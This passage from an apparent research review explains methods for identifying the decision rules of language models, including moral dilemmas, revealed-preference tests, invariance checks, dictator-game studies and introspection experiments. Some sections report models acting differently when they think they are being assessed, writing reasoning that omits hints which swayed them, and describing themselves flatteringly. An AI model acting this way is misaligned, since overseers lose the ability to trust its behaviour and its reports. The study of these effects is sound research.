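The results depended heavily on the dilemmas and the prompt. Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and this difference was larger in more capable models. A researcher could therefore make a model look more consequentialist by including more dilemmas with unequal groups. Models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, but mostly consequentialist ones when they explained their decision afterward. People may show a similar effect. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports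 that people who think about their reasons before choosing respond more to moral norms.

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and six other models to describe their ethics and explain their choices in five classic dilemmas. The models mostly agreed, and emphasised preventing harm and being fair. Neuman and colleagues treat the stated reasons as descriptions of the text, not as hidden causes of the choices. They also note that a model can justify refusing to push the man off the footbridge by appealing at once to a rule against killing, care for the victim and universal rights, so the answer may not fit a single category.

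### Choices between two named values

Other tests use conflicts between two specific values instead of the broad contrast between outcomes and rules. *Right vs. Right* (2024) uses dilemmas in which each option serves a different value. It tests whether a model's preference stays the same across rewordings and situations, and whether it changes when the prompt describes the consequences. It also tests whether a model follows a ranking of values that the prompt states or implies through examples. Following a stated ranking shows that the model can apply it, but not that it would rank the values that way without the prompt.

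These dilemmas can have the same confounds as the trolley problem. For example, an employee might have to either report a friend's mistake, which is honest, or keep quiet, which is loyal. A model that always reports may be favoring honesty over loyalty, favoring action over inaction, or choosing the option it predicts will prevent more harm. To separate these explanations, researchers can adapt the CNI design so that honesty requires inaction in half the dilemmas, such as declining to sign a false statement that would protect the friend. Within each half, they should also vary which option has the better consequences.

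Describing the consequences is a weaker test than reversing them. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compares models' decisions on 100 dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Depending on the model, the decision stayed the same in 73 to 97 per cent of the dilemmas. A model that rarely changes its decision may ignore consequences, or may have already inferred them from the dilemma.

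A large change in a model's preferences is ambiguous too. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one dilemma is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the prompt spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, people's preferences shifted moderately, while some models reversed theirs completely. But models from the GPT-4 and Claude families also reversed completely when the prompt mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety". Since anxiety is itself a harm, these models may have been weighing consequences or reacting to emotive language.

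### A tendency or a moral theory

A carefully estimated $C$ or $N$ shows how much a model's answers change with the consequences or the norm in a particular set of dilemmas. The CNI dilemmas are all about harm and care, so the estimates may not hold for other moral questions, such as fairness. They can also change with the kind of harm. Ludwig and colleagues found that people's $D$ was higher and their $U$ lower when the harm was a means to the good outcome than when it was a side effect.

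The estimates also don't show that a model holds a moral theory. A utilitarian who believes that killing one patient would destroy public trust in hospitals may refuse to give the student the drug, even to stop a deadly virus. If she expects such effects in most of the dilemmas, she will get a high $N$, even though she cares only about consequences. The researcher would have to ask about her beliefs separately, as with the medical decisions in the previous section.

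Even with known beliefs, different principles can produce the same estimates. Some deontologists would break a rule only if enough lives were at stake. Suppose a model follows the norm unless the other option saves at least 20 more lives, and that 30 per cent of each kind of dilemma where norms and consequences conflict meet that condition. Its $C$ is 0.3 and its $N$ is 1, the same as for a model that has a 30 per cent chance of following consequences on every dilemma and otherwise follows the norm. Repeating each dilemma would distinguish the two, because the model with a threshold gives the same answer every time. Changing the number of lives from 5 to 50 while keeping the story the same would then show whether the threshold explains its answers.

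## Checking whether any single rule describes the model

A classifier always returns its best candidate, even if every candidate is wrong. The earlier comparison with an unrestricted statistical model can expose a bad fit. A good fit is harder to interpret, because a set of rules that allows almost every pattern of answers will fit almost any model. The candidates therefore need to be tested as a group, by measuring how many of the model's answers they fit and how many other answers they would have fitted just as well.

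### Testing every utility function at once

Suppose a model has 10 dollars to spend on apples and loaves of bread. When apples cost 1 dollar and loaves cost 2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When apples cost 2 dollars and loaves cost 1, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8 dollars. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good makes both purchases optimal.

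The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids contradictions like this one, including longer cycles through several purchases. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) restates Afriat's theorem that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function makes every purchase optimal. A researcher can therefore test for all such functions with one check, without listing them.

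Researchers usually also report how serious the contradictions are. The *critical cost efficiency index* is 1 if there are none and falls as the chooser wastes more money. In the example it is 0.8, because the model could have bought the other basket for 80 per cent of what it spent.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in four domains: risk, time, payments to oneself or another person, and food. The average index was at least 0.997 in every domain, higher than the average for human subjects.

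These scores don't show that GPT considered what the goods were. Someone who always spends half the budget on each good also satisfies GARP perfectly. GPT responded to prices more than such a person would, but its fitted preferences were nearly the same in all four domains. Its estimated weight on one good ranged from 0.50 to 0.51, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 for humans, and its estimated utility curvature ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, compared with 0.33 to 0.98 for humans. A model that applied one formula to any pair of goods would produce the same result.

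GARP also treats each choice as exact, whereas a language model's choices are often random. A random utility test instead checks whether the choice probabilities could come from any mixture of fixed rankings. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee 40 per cent of the time, but picks tea 60 per cent of the time when juice is also available. No mixture of rankings allows this, because every ranking that puts tea first among the three drinks also puts it ahead of coffee. A model that followed a different ranking in each conversation would still pass, so a clear failure is strong evidence against stable preferences of any kind. The test is slow with many options because the number of possible rankings grows quickly, but *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) introduces faster methods. With 35 options, they cut the time for one repeated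 step from about 2,067 seconds to about 7.

### How easily random choices pass

In the example with apples and bread, the two purchases contradict each other only if the model buys fewer than 3⅓ apples the first time and fewer than 3⅓ loaves the second. Someone who picked a random point on each budget would do both one time in nine, so they would pass the test 89 per cent of the time. Bronars proposed measuring a test's *power* as the probability that random choices fail it, which is 11 per cent here.

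Using many budgets makes the test much harder to pass. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama all had significantly higher efficiency indices than simulated agents that each made 25 random decisions.

Adding goods, by contrast, makes GARP easier to satisfy by chance. In Crawford and Tian's two-budget example, random choices satisfy it 82 per cent of the time with two goods and 95 per cent with three. They prove that, if prices vary enough and the number of budgets is fixed, this share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. If a model fills a basket from hundreds of products on only a few occasions, passing the test may therefore be almost no evidence that a single rule describes its choices.

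Allowing errors also makes a test easier to pass by chance. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people consider decisions separately or together, random choices pass one of the tests 43 per cent of the time if no errors are allowed and 59 per cent if two are.

### Subtracting what a theory allows

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, note that a passed test may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They distinguish the two with a measure by the economist Reinhard Selten:

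$$\text{predictive success} = \text{hit rate} - \text{area}$$

A theory's score is its hit rate, the share of cases it fits, minus its area, the share of possible patterns it allows. A theory that allows 90 per cent of patterns and fits 95 per cent of cases scores 0.05. One that allows 10 per cent and fits 80 per cent scores 0.70, even though it fits fewer cases. If the choices are random, a theory scores about zero on average.

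Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker together have eight possible patterns of answers. CDT, EDT and FDT predict three of them, so the area is 0.375. If 90 per cent of a model's runs match one of the three, the score is 0.525. If the researcher also accepts runs with one error, the three theories allow seven of the eight patterns, and a perfect hit rate scores only 0.125. With 12 questions, the theories and all their one-error variants would cover at most 39 of 4,096 patterns, so a high hit rate would still be informative.

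*The Predictive Success of Theories of Strategic Thinking* (Rojo Arjona, Fragiadakis and Kovaliukaite, 2019) adapts Selten's measure to test how much of the accuracy of level-*k* theories comes from allowing many choices.

The area counts all patterns as equally likely, which poorly describes how language models fail. For example, a model that always picks the first option will score a perfect hit rate for EDT if the researcher always lists EDT's answer first. Randomising the order of the options fixes this case. More generally, the researcher should compare the theory's hit rate with that of simple habits as well as with chance.

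### Completeness and restrictiveness

Selten's measure fails for theories with a numerical parameter. Suppose a model states the sure amount it would accept in place of each of 20 lotteries. A theory whose only parameter is the degree of risk aversion predicts 20 exact amounts for each value of that parameter, so its predictions form a curve, which has no volume in 20-dimensional space. Einsiedler explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) that every such theory gets an area of zero, however many patterns it can approximate.

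The economist Drew Fudenberg and his colleagues developed two measures that avoid the problem. *Completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement in prediction that a theory delivers on new data:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $E$ is the prediction error. If a naive guess is wrong on 50 per cent of a model's choices, the theory on 20 per cent and the best possible predictor on 10 per cent, completeness is 30/40, or 75 per cent. With human subjects, researchers often estimate the best possible error by training a machine-learning system on the same data. With a language model, they can sample each item many times and calculate the best possible error from the choice probabilities.

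*Restrictiveness* measures how badly a theory fits hypothetical behaviour. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generate random data sets that meet only basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less, and fit the theory to each. A theory that fits nearly all of them is not restrictive, so its success with real data is less impressive.

Einsiedler adds that researchers rarely leave a theory's parameters open. Prospect theory, for instance, comes with a literature on plausible values. In data on how people value lotteries, prospect theory with values from that literature kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted to the data. Expected utility theory kept 85 per cent, and disappointment aversion, in which people dislike outcomes that fall short of their expectations, kept 3 per cent. A researcher can run the same check on a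 language model by estimating a parameter from one set of prompts and using that value to predict choices on another.

### Changes that should make no difference

An *invariance test* changes an item in a way that should not affect the choice under any candidate rule. The researcher might swap the order of the options, rename them, reword or translate the question, or convert dollars to cents. If the model's choice reliably changes, none of the candidate rules fully describes the model.

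Several results already described are failures of this kind, such as models picking the first-listed move in matching pennies or cooperating more or less depending on the scale of the payoffs. Buchanan and Foster measured two more in their portfolio experiment. They offered each model a choice between two identical portfolios and scored how evenly it treated the labels, with 1 meaning no preference. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

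A preference for one label can hide the model's preference between options that differ slightly. It does no harm when the options are identical, since breaking ties by position is compatible with any rule. Suppose the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 2 when portfolio X has the label A, and by 1 when X has the label B. The model will usually answer "A" both times, as if it had no preference between the portfolios. Its preference for X is half the difference between the two gaps, 0.5, and its preference for the label A is half their sum, 1.5. Buchanan and Foster used this calculation to remove the effect of position, which works if the effect is the same in both orders.

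The second failure is that adding a third portfolio, clearly worse than one of the original two, changed the odds between those two. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. This failure is harder to explain away than the first, because a mixture of fixed rankings can't produce any change in these odds if the model never picks the inferior portfolio. The changes would rarely reverse a choice, though, unless the original two were close in value.

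Wording can have a larger effect. When Chen and colleagues expressed prices in a less standard way, GPT-3.5's average efficiency index for choices about risk fell from 0.998 to 0.901, and for choices about payments to oneself or another person it fell to 0.698. Offering 11 options instead of letting the model divide the budget freely lowered the index for risk to 0.843. Raising the temperature made no significant difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of such tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

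A change counts as an invariance test only if every candidate rule predicts that it will have no effect. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 fails this requirement if any candidate has logit errors. Translation is risky too, because the word for "cooperate" may have moral overtones in one language but not in another.

### Fairness in the dictator game

The Federal Reserve study *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of check. Open-weight models played the dictator game, in which one player offers another a share $p$ of a pot of money. The giver keeps the rest if the other player accepts and everything if they refuse. A selfish giver would therefore offer nothing, but most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot.

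The researchers fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which a giver dislikes inequality:

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures how much a player dislikes getting more than the other player, and $\beta$ how much they dislike getting less. Most AI models' estimates were higher than is typical for people. For offers below half, giving away one more dollar costs the giver a dollar and narrows the gap by two. The best offer is therefore half if $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all offers from nothing to half are equally good. Because $\alpha$ values of 1 and 4 predict the same best offer, only the pattern of errors can distinguish them. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the utility model could explain essentially any behaviour they observed, so its fit is weak evidence that the AI models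 care about equality.

The prompts also varied in who made the decision. The model either advised "Player A", took the role of Player A in a game described in the third person, or played directly against the user. The table shows the estimated offers when the prompt did not ask for reasons.

| Model | Adviser | Role of Player A | Direct player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
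| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models could appear either selfish or fair, depending on the prompt. An adviser may reasonably put its client's interests first, so the first column isn't a pure invariance test. But the model is the giver in both of the other columns, and the Mistral models offered very different amounts in those two.

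Cook and colleagues also shifted the models' offers by changing their internal activity. They ran the models on pairs of prompts that differed mainly in what they told the model to be, for example "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity. Adding a multiple of this difference to a model's activity during the dictator game moved its offers towards nothing or towards half. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers.

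### Famous problems

A model that recognises a problem may repeat an answer from its training data. When asked for reasons in the dictator game, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That finding comes from the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the dictator game the giver loses nothing if the other player refuses, so acceptance rates are irrelevant. Gemma 3 offered almost nothing because, it said, the other player would probably accept something rather than nothing, which is also reasoning for the ultimatum game. If the models confused the games, their offers may reflect an attempt to avoid refusal more than a dislike of inequality. Asking the models in a separate conversation what each player gets after a refusal would show whether they had understood the rules.

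The usual remedy is to change the cover story but keep the same structure. Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a foreign-exchange trade, in which a trader may offer a buyer a discount but receives the full price if the buyer declines. The payoffs stayed the same, but Llama 4's offers fell to zero. The written reasoning suggested that the new story worked partly by making models less likely to draw on the academic literature.

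However, the story also changed features that a fair-minded giver could care about. The trader already owns the asset, whereas the players divide a common pot, and an institutional buyer has a weaker claim to a gift than a fellow player. Someone who consistently shares windfalls but not earnings would make the same switch. A better cover story would change only the setting and keep ownership and the relationship between the players the same.

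A model may recognise the structure of a disguised problem, as Kimi did with twin prisoner's dilemmas about market stalls, so disguise alone is not enough. A stronger design varies the story and the payoffs independently. The researcher writes a famous and an unfamiliar version of the problem, each with the original payoffs and with payoffs that reverse the rule's recommendation. A model that follows the rule changes its answer with the payoffs in both stories, while one that has memorised an answer keeps giving it in the famous story even when the payoffs change.

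### Personas

Giving a model a persona, such as "you are a 54-year-old secretary", can change its choices even when the problem stays the same. Cook and colleagues had seven models play the dictator game with 60 personas. For Gemma 3, the persona explained about two thirds of the variation in offers, and personas with business, education or science backgrounds tended to offer less. For the other six models, the persona explained less than 6 per cent.

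Other studies also give mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that demographic details in the prompt had no effect on GPT-3.5's consistency or its estimated preferences. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study by Wen (2025) in which giving models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made their choices substantially less consistent with GARP.

To limit this problem, a researcher can run every item with no persona and with a random sample of personas, then report how much of the variation in choices the items and the personas each explain. The comparison should use choices averaged over repeated samples. Otherwise, if a model's answers vary a lot between samples, noise will account for most of the variation and the model will appear insensitive to personas.

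### Choices made for an examiner

A model may also choose differently if it thinks someone is assessing it. Cook and colleagues cite work by Salecha and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied its answers might be judged. That study used personality questionnaires, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is for economic or moral choices. Anthropic raised the same concern about Mythos 5's refusal to pay in XOR blackmail.

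A researcher can measure how the setting affects a model's choices by presenting the same choice as a multiple-choice question, as the same question with a statement that experts will grade the answer, and as an ordinary work task in which the choice comes up in passing. If the model chooses the same way in the first two but differently in the third, the rule may hold only in tests. The work task should have the same payoffs and affect the same people, since changing either could also change the choice.

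Even when a test looks like real work, the model may not believe that it is. Gui and Toubia (2023) recommend the opposite approach, telling the model which details the experiment varies. This can stop the model from guessing why a detail changed, but it may also encourage the model to give the answers it thinks the experimenter wants. Running the test both ways shows whether the conclusion depends on what the model believes about the experiment.

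### Testing the battery on a known rule

A researcher can validate a battery of questions on real errors instead of simulated ones by giving a language model a known rule and checking whether the battery recovers it.

Instructing a model to follow a rule is easy, but if the method doesn't recover that rule, the cause is unclear. When Yamin and colleagues told models how to weigh diagnostic errors, the weights they recovered often differed from the instructions. The models may not have followed the instructions well, or the method may have mismeasured the weights. Training a model to follow the rule offers more control, because the researcher can check how closely the model's choice probabilities match the target.

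Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy towards a risk-aversion parameter of 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, and another towards 0.0045, then estimated the parameter from portfolios that the models had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560, about 13 per cent below and 1.3 per cent above their targets. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but their standard errors give intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.004527 to 0.004593, so both targets fall just outside. These small misses could come from the training as easily as from the estimation.

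The trained models also show what scores to expect from a model whose rule is known. The more risk-averse copy scored 0.80 for resistance to an irrelevant third option, below the original model's 0.92. A model whose choices closely match a target rule can therefore still score 0.80 on that test.

This validation covers the value of one parameter. The training and the estimation used the same utility formula, so the experiment could not show whether the method would detect a different kind of rule. To test that, one team could train separate copies of a model to maximise expected utility, to follow prospect theory and to take the option with the smallest possible loss. A second team would then try to classify the copies without knowing which is which. At least one copy should follow a rule that isn't on the second team's list, because a good battery should be able to show that none of its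 candidate rules fits.

### What the rule belongs to

A researcher may want to attribute a rule to a model's weights, to the weights with a particular prompt and settings, or to a single run. Data from one prompt support only the last two claims.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) show in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* that changing a model's reasoning setting can greatly change how it chooses. In their task, a player repeatedly presses any of four buttons, each of which shows red or green, then names the one biased towards red. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose which button to press almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, its final answer had a 52 per cent probability of being right, given the evidence it had collected. With extended reasoning, that probability was 80 per cent, and its presses followed the evidence much more closely.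 Fitted parameters for memory and strategy also changed with the amount of reasoning, although the model's weights were the same.

To claim that a rule describes the model's weights, a researcher needs to choose a sample of prompts, personas and reasoning settings in advance and show that the rule predicts the model's choices across that sample. A model may also adopt a rule at the start of each conversation and follow it throughout that conversation. The researcher can then report how often the model adopts each rule under a given prompt.

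Sometimes the right conclusion is that no stable rule exists. Cook and colleagues came close to this in their second experiment, in which models looking for work had to accept a daily wage or wait for a better offer. Before estimating a model's patience, they checked whether it had a minimum acceptable wage. A model passed if a switch at some wage described its answers better than a constant acceptance rate, if it accepted more often above that wage than below it, and if it erred less than half the time on each side.

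Gemma 3 nearly always passed, while the smallest model, Mistral v0.3, seldom did. Mistral v0.3 failed because it accepted almost every offer, which is a stable rule but doesn't reveal how patient the model is.

Among the models that did have a minimum wage, the estimates of patience were unstable. Most average estimates put the value of a dollar tomorrow at between 20 and 80 cents today, and estimates for the same model and prompt typically had a standard deviation of 20 to 30 cents. Changing the story from selling a financial asset to searching for a job raised the estimate by 46 cents for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 38 cents for Phi 4. Phi 4's estimate also rose with the average wage on offer and fell as the unemployment benefit rose, although patience should depend on neither. A fixed degree of patience therefore did not explain how these models decided which offers to accept.

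Before concluding that a model has no stable rule, a researcher should show that the same battery, with the same number of samples, recovers the rule of a model trained to follow one. The researcher should also show that irrelevant alterations change the model's choices even when the options are far apart in value, and that simple habits, such as picking the first option, don't explain the changes. If the model follows one rule in one kind of prompt and another rule elsewhere, the researcher should report both rules and the conditions for each. If there is no such pattern, the measured choice probabilities for each prompt can still predict the model's answers to those prompts.

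## Evidence other than the final choice

Two rules that recommend the same act can require different information or different steps. Researchers may therefore be able to tell such rules apart by observing what a player reads or works out before choosing.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economic theory exists to explain decisions, so only decisions should test it. Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, replies that the reasoning behind a decision affects what a player will do in the next game. He describes a bargaining experiment with up to three rounds, in which players had to open a box on the screen to see the sum at stake in each round. Working out the equilibrium offer requires the sums for rounds two and three, but 19 per cent of players never opened the second box and 10 per cent never opened the third. If one of these players made the equilibrium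 offer, it would be a coincidence, and nobody should expect that player to make the equilibrium offer again with different sums.

### Recording what players look up

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, used this technique to classify players. In their main treatment, 45 people played 18 games with hidden payoffs, which they could reveal one at a time as often as they liked. The candidate types included level 1, level 2, D1 and an "Optimistic" type that picks the move with the highest possible payoff. The first three also appear in the guessing games described earlier.

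Level 1 and Optimistic make the same choice in all 18 games. Level 2 and D1 make different choices in only two, but they need to look at different payoffs. A level-2 player reads all of the partner's payoffs to work out what a level-1 partner would do, then reads only her own payoffs for that move. A D1 player checks whether the partner has a move that is never worth making, then averages her own payoffs over the partner's remaining moves. The table gives the smallest average number of payoffs each type must open per game and the estimated share of players of each type.

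| Type | Own payoffs | Partner's payoffs | Share, from choices alone | Share, from choices and look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 5.8 | 0 | 24%, including Optimistic | 45% |
| Optimistic | 5.8 | 0 | counted with level 1 | 2% |
| Level 2 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 50% | 44% |
| D1 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 18% | 0% |

Level-1 and Optimistic players need the same payoffs, so only the order in which they open them separates the two types. A level-1 player has to add up or compare payoffs row by row or column by column, while an Optimistic player can scan them in any order. Adding the look-ups to the analysis raised the number of people it could assign to one type with at least 90 per cent probability from 38 to 43. The look-ups also moved some people from the joint label "level 1 or Optimistic" to one of those two types, and another 16 people changed type altogether.

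These gains depend on assumptions about how people search. Costa-Gomes and colleagues assumed that players open every payoff their type requires, and that they open payoffs one after another when comparing them. Someone who memorised the whole table first would violate the second assumption. That assumption seems reasonable for most people, since players whom the researchers had trained to find the equilibrium searched in the expected order in 89 per cent of games. The disappearance of D1 is less certain. In a more cautious analysis, which used look-ups only to weight each choice, D1's share was 20 per cent. Level 1's share in that analysis was still higher than Optimistic's, at 23 per cent compared with zero.

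A language model reads its whole prompt at once, so it has nothing to look up. A researcher could put the payoffs behind a tool that reveals one per request. However, a model might request all of them by default, and since every answer stays in its context, it never has to request the same payoff twice. Charging a small fee per request would discourage requesting everything, but it would also change the problem.

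### Written reasoning

The nearest counterpart to look-up data is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) shows how this text can distinguish procedures with similar results. The researchers gave the model Phi-4 puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and told it to use one of four reasoning strategies. Its accuracy was between 45 and 49 per cent with every strategy, so one can hardly tell from the scores which one it used. The researchers then labelled 100 replies per prompt by hand. Without instructions on strategy, Phi-4 assumed that a character was truthful and traced the consequences in 88 per cent of replies, and built a chain of deductions in 12 per cent. When the prompt asked for a chain of deductions, it built one in 61 per cent.

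Those labels describe the written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. It also cites work that used models' internal activity to show that some reach an answer early but keep writing reasoning as if the answer were still open.

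These two models date from early 2025, and no single rate carries over to other models or tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than models without extended reasoning, but that study used only hints about the user's opinion and one set of exam questions. None of this work measures a comparable rate for Newcomb's problem or the CNI dilemmas.

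Unfaithful text can still be evidence if its contents differ between rules. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent needs the predictor's accuracy to solve Newcomb's problem. Suppose that models whose choice depends on the accuracy mention it in 25 per cent of replies, and models that ignore it do so in 5 per cent. A mention then favours dependence by five to one, while an omission favours the alternative by only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3 to one, so one mention outweighs several omissions. This result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. A model that recites the literature on a famous problem will mention the accuracy whether or not it uses it, and a mention is then no evidence of dependence.

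Editing a model's written reasoning is a stronger test than reading it. In the version of Newcomb's problem with 2,000 dollars and a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, a model using EDT would write that taking one box is worth 1,800 dollars and taking two is worth 1,200. The researcher can swap the two figures and let the model continue. If it still takes one box without correcting the error, its choice didn't depend on the figures. If it switches to two boxes, its choice can depend on them. The test works best when the calculation is too long for the model to do without writing it down, because the model then has to use the text to reach its answer.

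### Asking the model for its rule

Self-reports are cheaper, and researchers can check them against choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional shoppers. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each shopper valued an option by

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$, such as ceiling height, and $w_i$ is a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per shopper and never saw the weights. In new conversations, the researchers estimated the weights behind each model's choices, and separately asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

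The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For copies without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports didn't simply reflect what most buyers want. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, including for shoppers whose weights had not appeared in those examples.

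A model can report its preferences accurately without observing how it decides. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training could have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model retrieves when asked. This hardly matters for prediction, but it matters for a claim about what the model computes, because the stored description could later stop matching the process that makes the choices.

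Models' reports about behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into them are much less accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations, each with many situations, to measure how often models did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and compared those predictions with several alternatives.

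| Basis for predicting a model's rates | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer to the same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
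| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself matched its own behaviour barely better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Asking about the model itself, rather than about AI agents in general, mostly made the answers more flattering and lowered the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not significantly more accurate about themselves than smaller models, though a small improvement is possible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used a similar comparison on 21 open models and found a similar result for judgements about grammar.

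The two sets of results may differ because the models had to report different kinds of things. Plunkett's models applied the same five weights in every choice for a given shopper, so the weights had some effect each time. A rate across dozens of situations, by contrast, is not present in any single computation. A decision rule could resemble either the weights or the rate. A model that applies EDT on every item might be able to report it, while a model whose choices merely add up to an EDT-like pattern has no such rule to report.

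A stated theory may therefore be a learned opinion about decision theory, or about what AI models believe. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both name FDT every time, which a shared opinion would explain as well as a shared rule would. Blandfort and Pawar's controls would help here. A researcher can ask which theory a capable AI model would follow, then test whether each model's statement about itself predicts its choices better than that general answer or other models' statements do. As with the diagnostic costs described earlier, she should ask what the model *would* do, not what it should do.

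### Looking inside the network

With an open-weight model, a researcher can check whether reports and choices have a common source. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the shopping experiment with Qwen3 32B and tested the model during training. Their results show that a model can follow a rule for some time before it can state it. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices already followed the trained weights (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

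They then trained 32 pairs of models on new shoppers, with one faithful and one unfaithful reporter in each pair, and scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The overlap between the two sets of contributions, where 1 means the same pattern, averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both kinds of model. Choices also relied most on that layer in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

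This is some evidence that faithful reports draw on the preferences that drive the choices, instead of on a separate description. But every faithful model started from the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one from the earlier, so the overlap might be a by-product of longer training. A second experiment makes that less likely, because training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model made its reports markedly more accurate than training all 40. The location of the preferences therefore seems to matter.

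Other researchers look for the rule in the network's internal activity. They can use a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts something from that activity, such as whether an act breaks a duty. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter that activity and see whether the answer changes.

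In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) used probes on three small, older models to find attention heads (the components that move information between words) that carried information relevant to both utilitarian and deontological judgements. They then blocked the path from these heads to later units that they associated with only one of the two theories. The table shows the average probability that a model named utilitarianism and not deontology when explaining its view of an everyday dilemma.

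| Model | No intervention | Pushed towards utilitarianism | Pushed towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |

Vicuna's score moved in the wrong direction in the middle column. The larger problem is that the score records which theory the text mentions, not which act the model recommends. Yuan and colleagues had also selected the later units by how closely they matched the network's output for an indicator word such as "deontology", so weakening those units could make the word rarer without changing any moral judgement. Running the CNI dilemmas with and without the intervention would show whether $C$ or $N$ changes too. Cook and colleagues' intervention in the dictator game is better evidence in this respect because it changed the model's offers. But pushing a model towards equal offers does not show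 that it was following a fairness rule before the intervention.

### Several algorithms in one network

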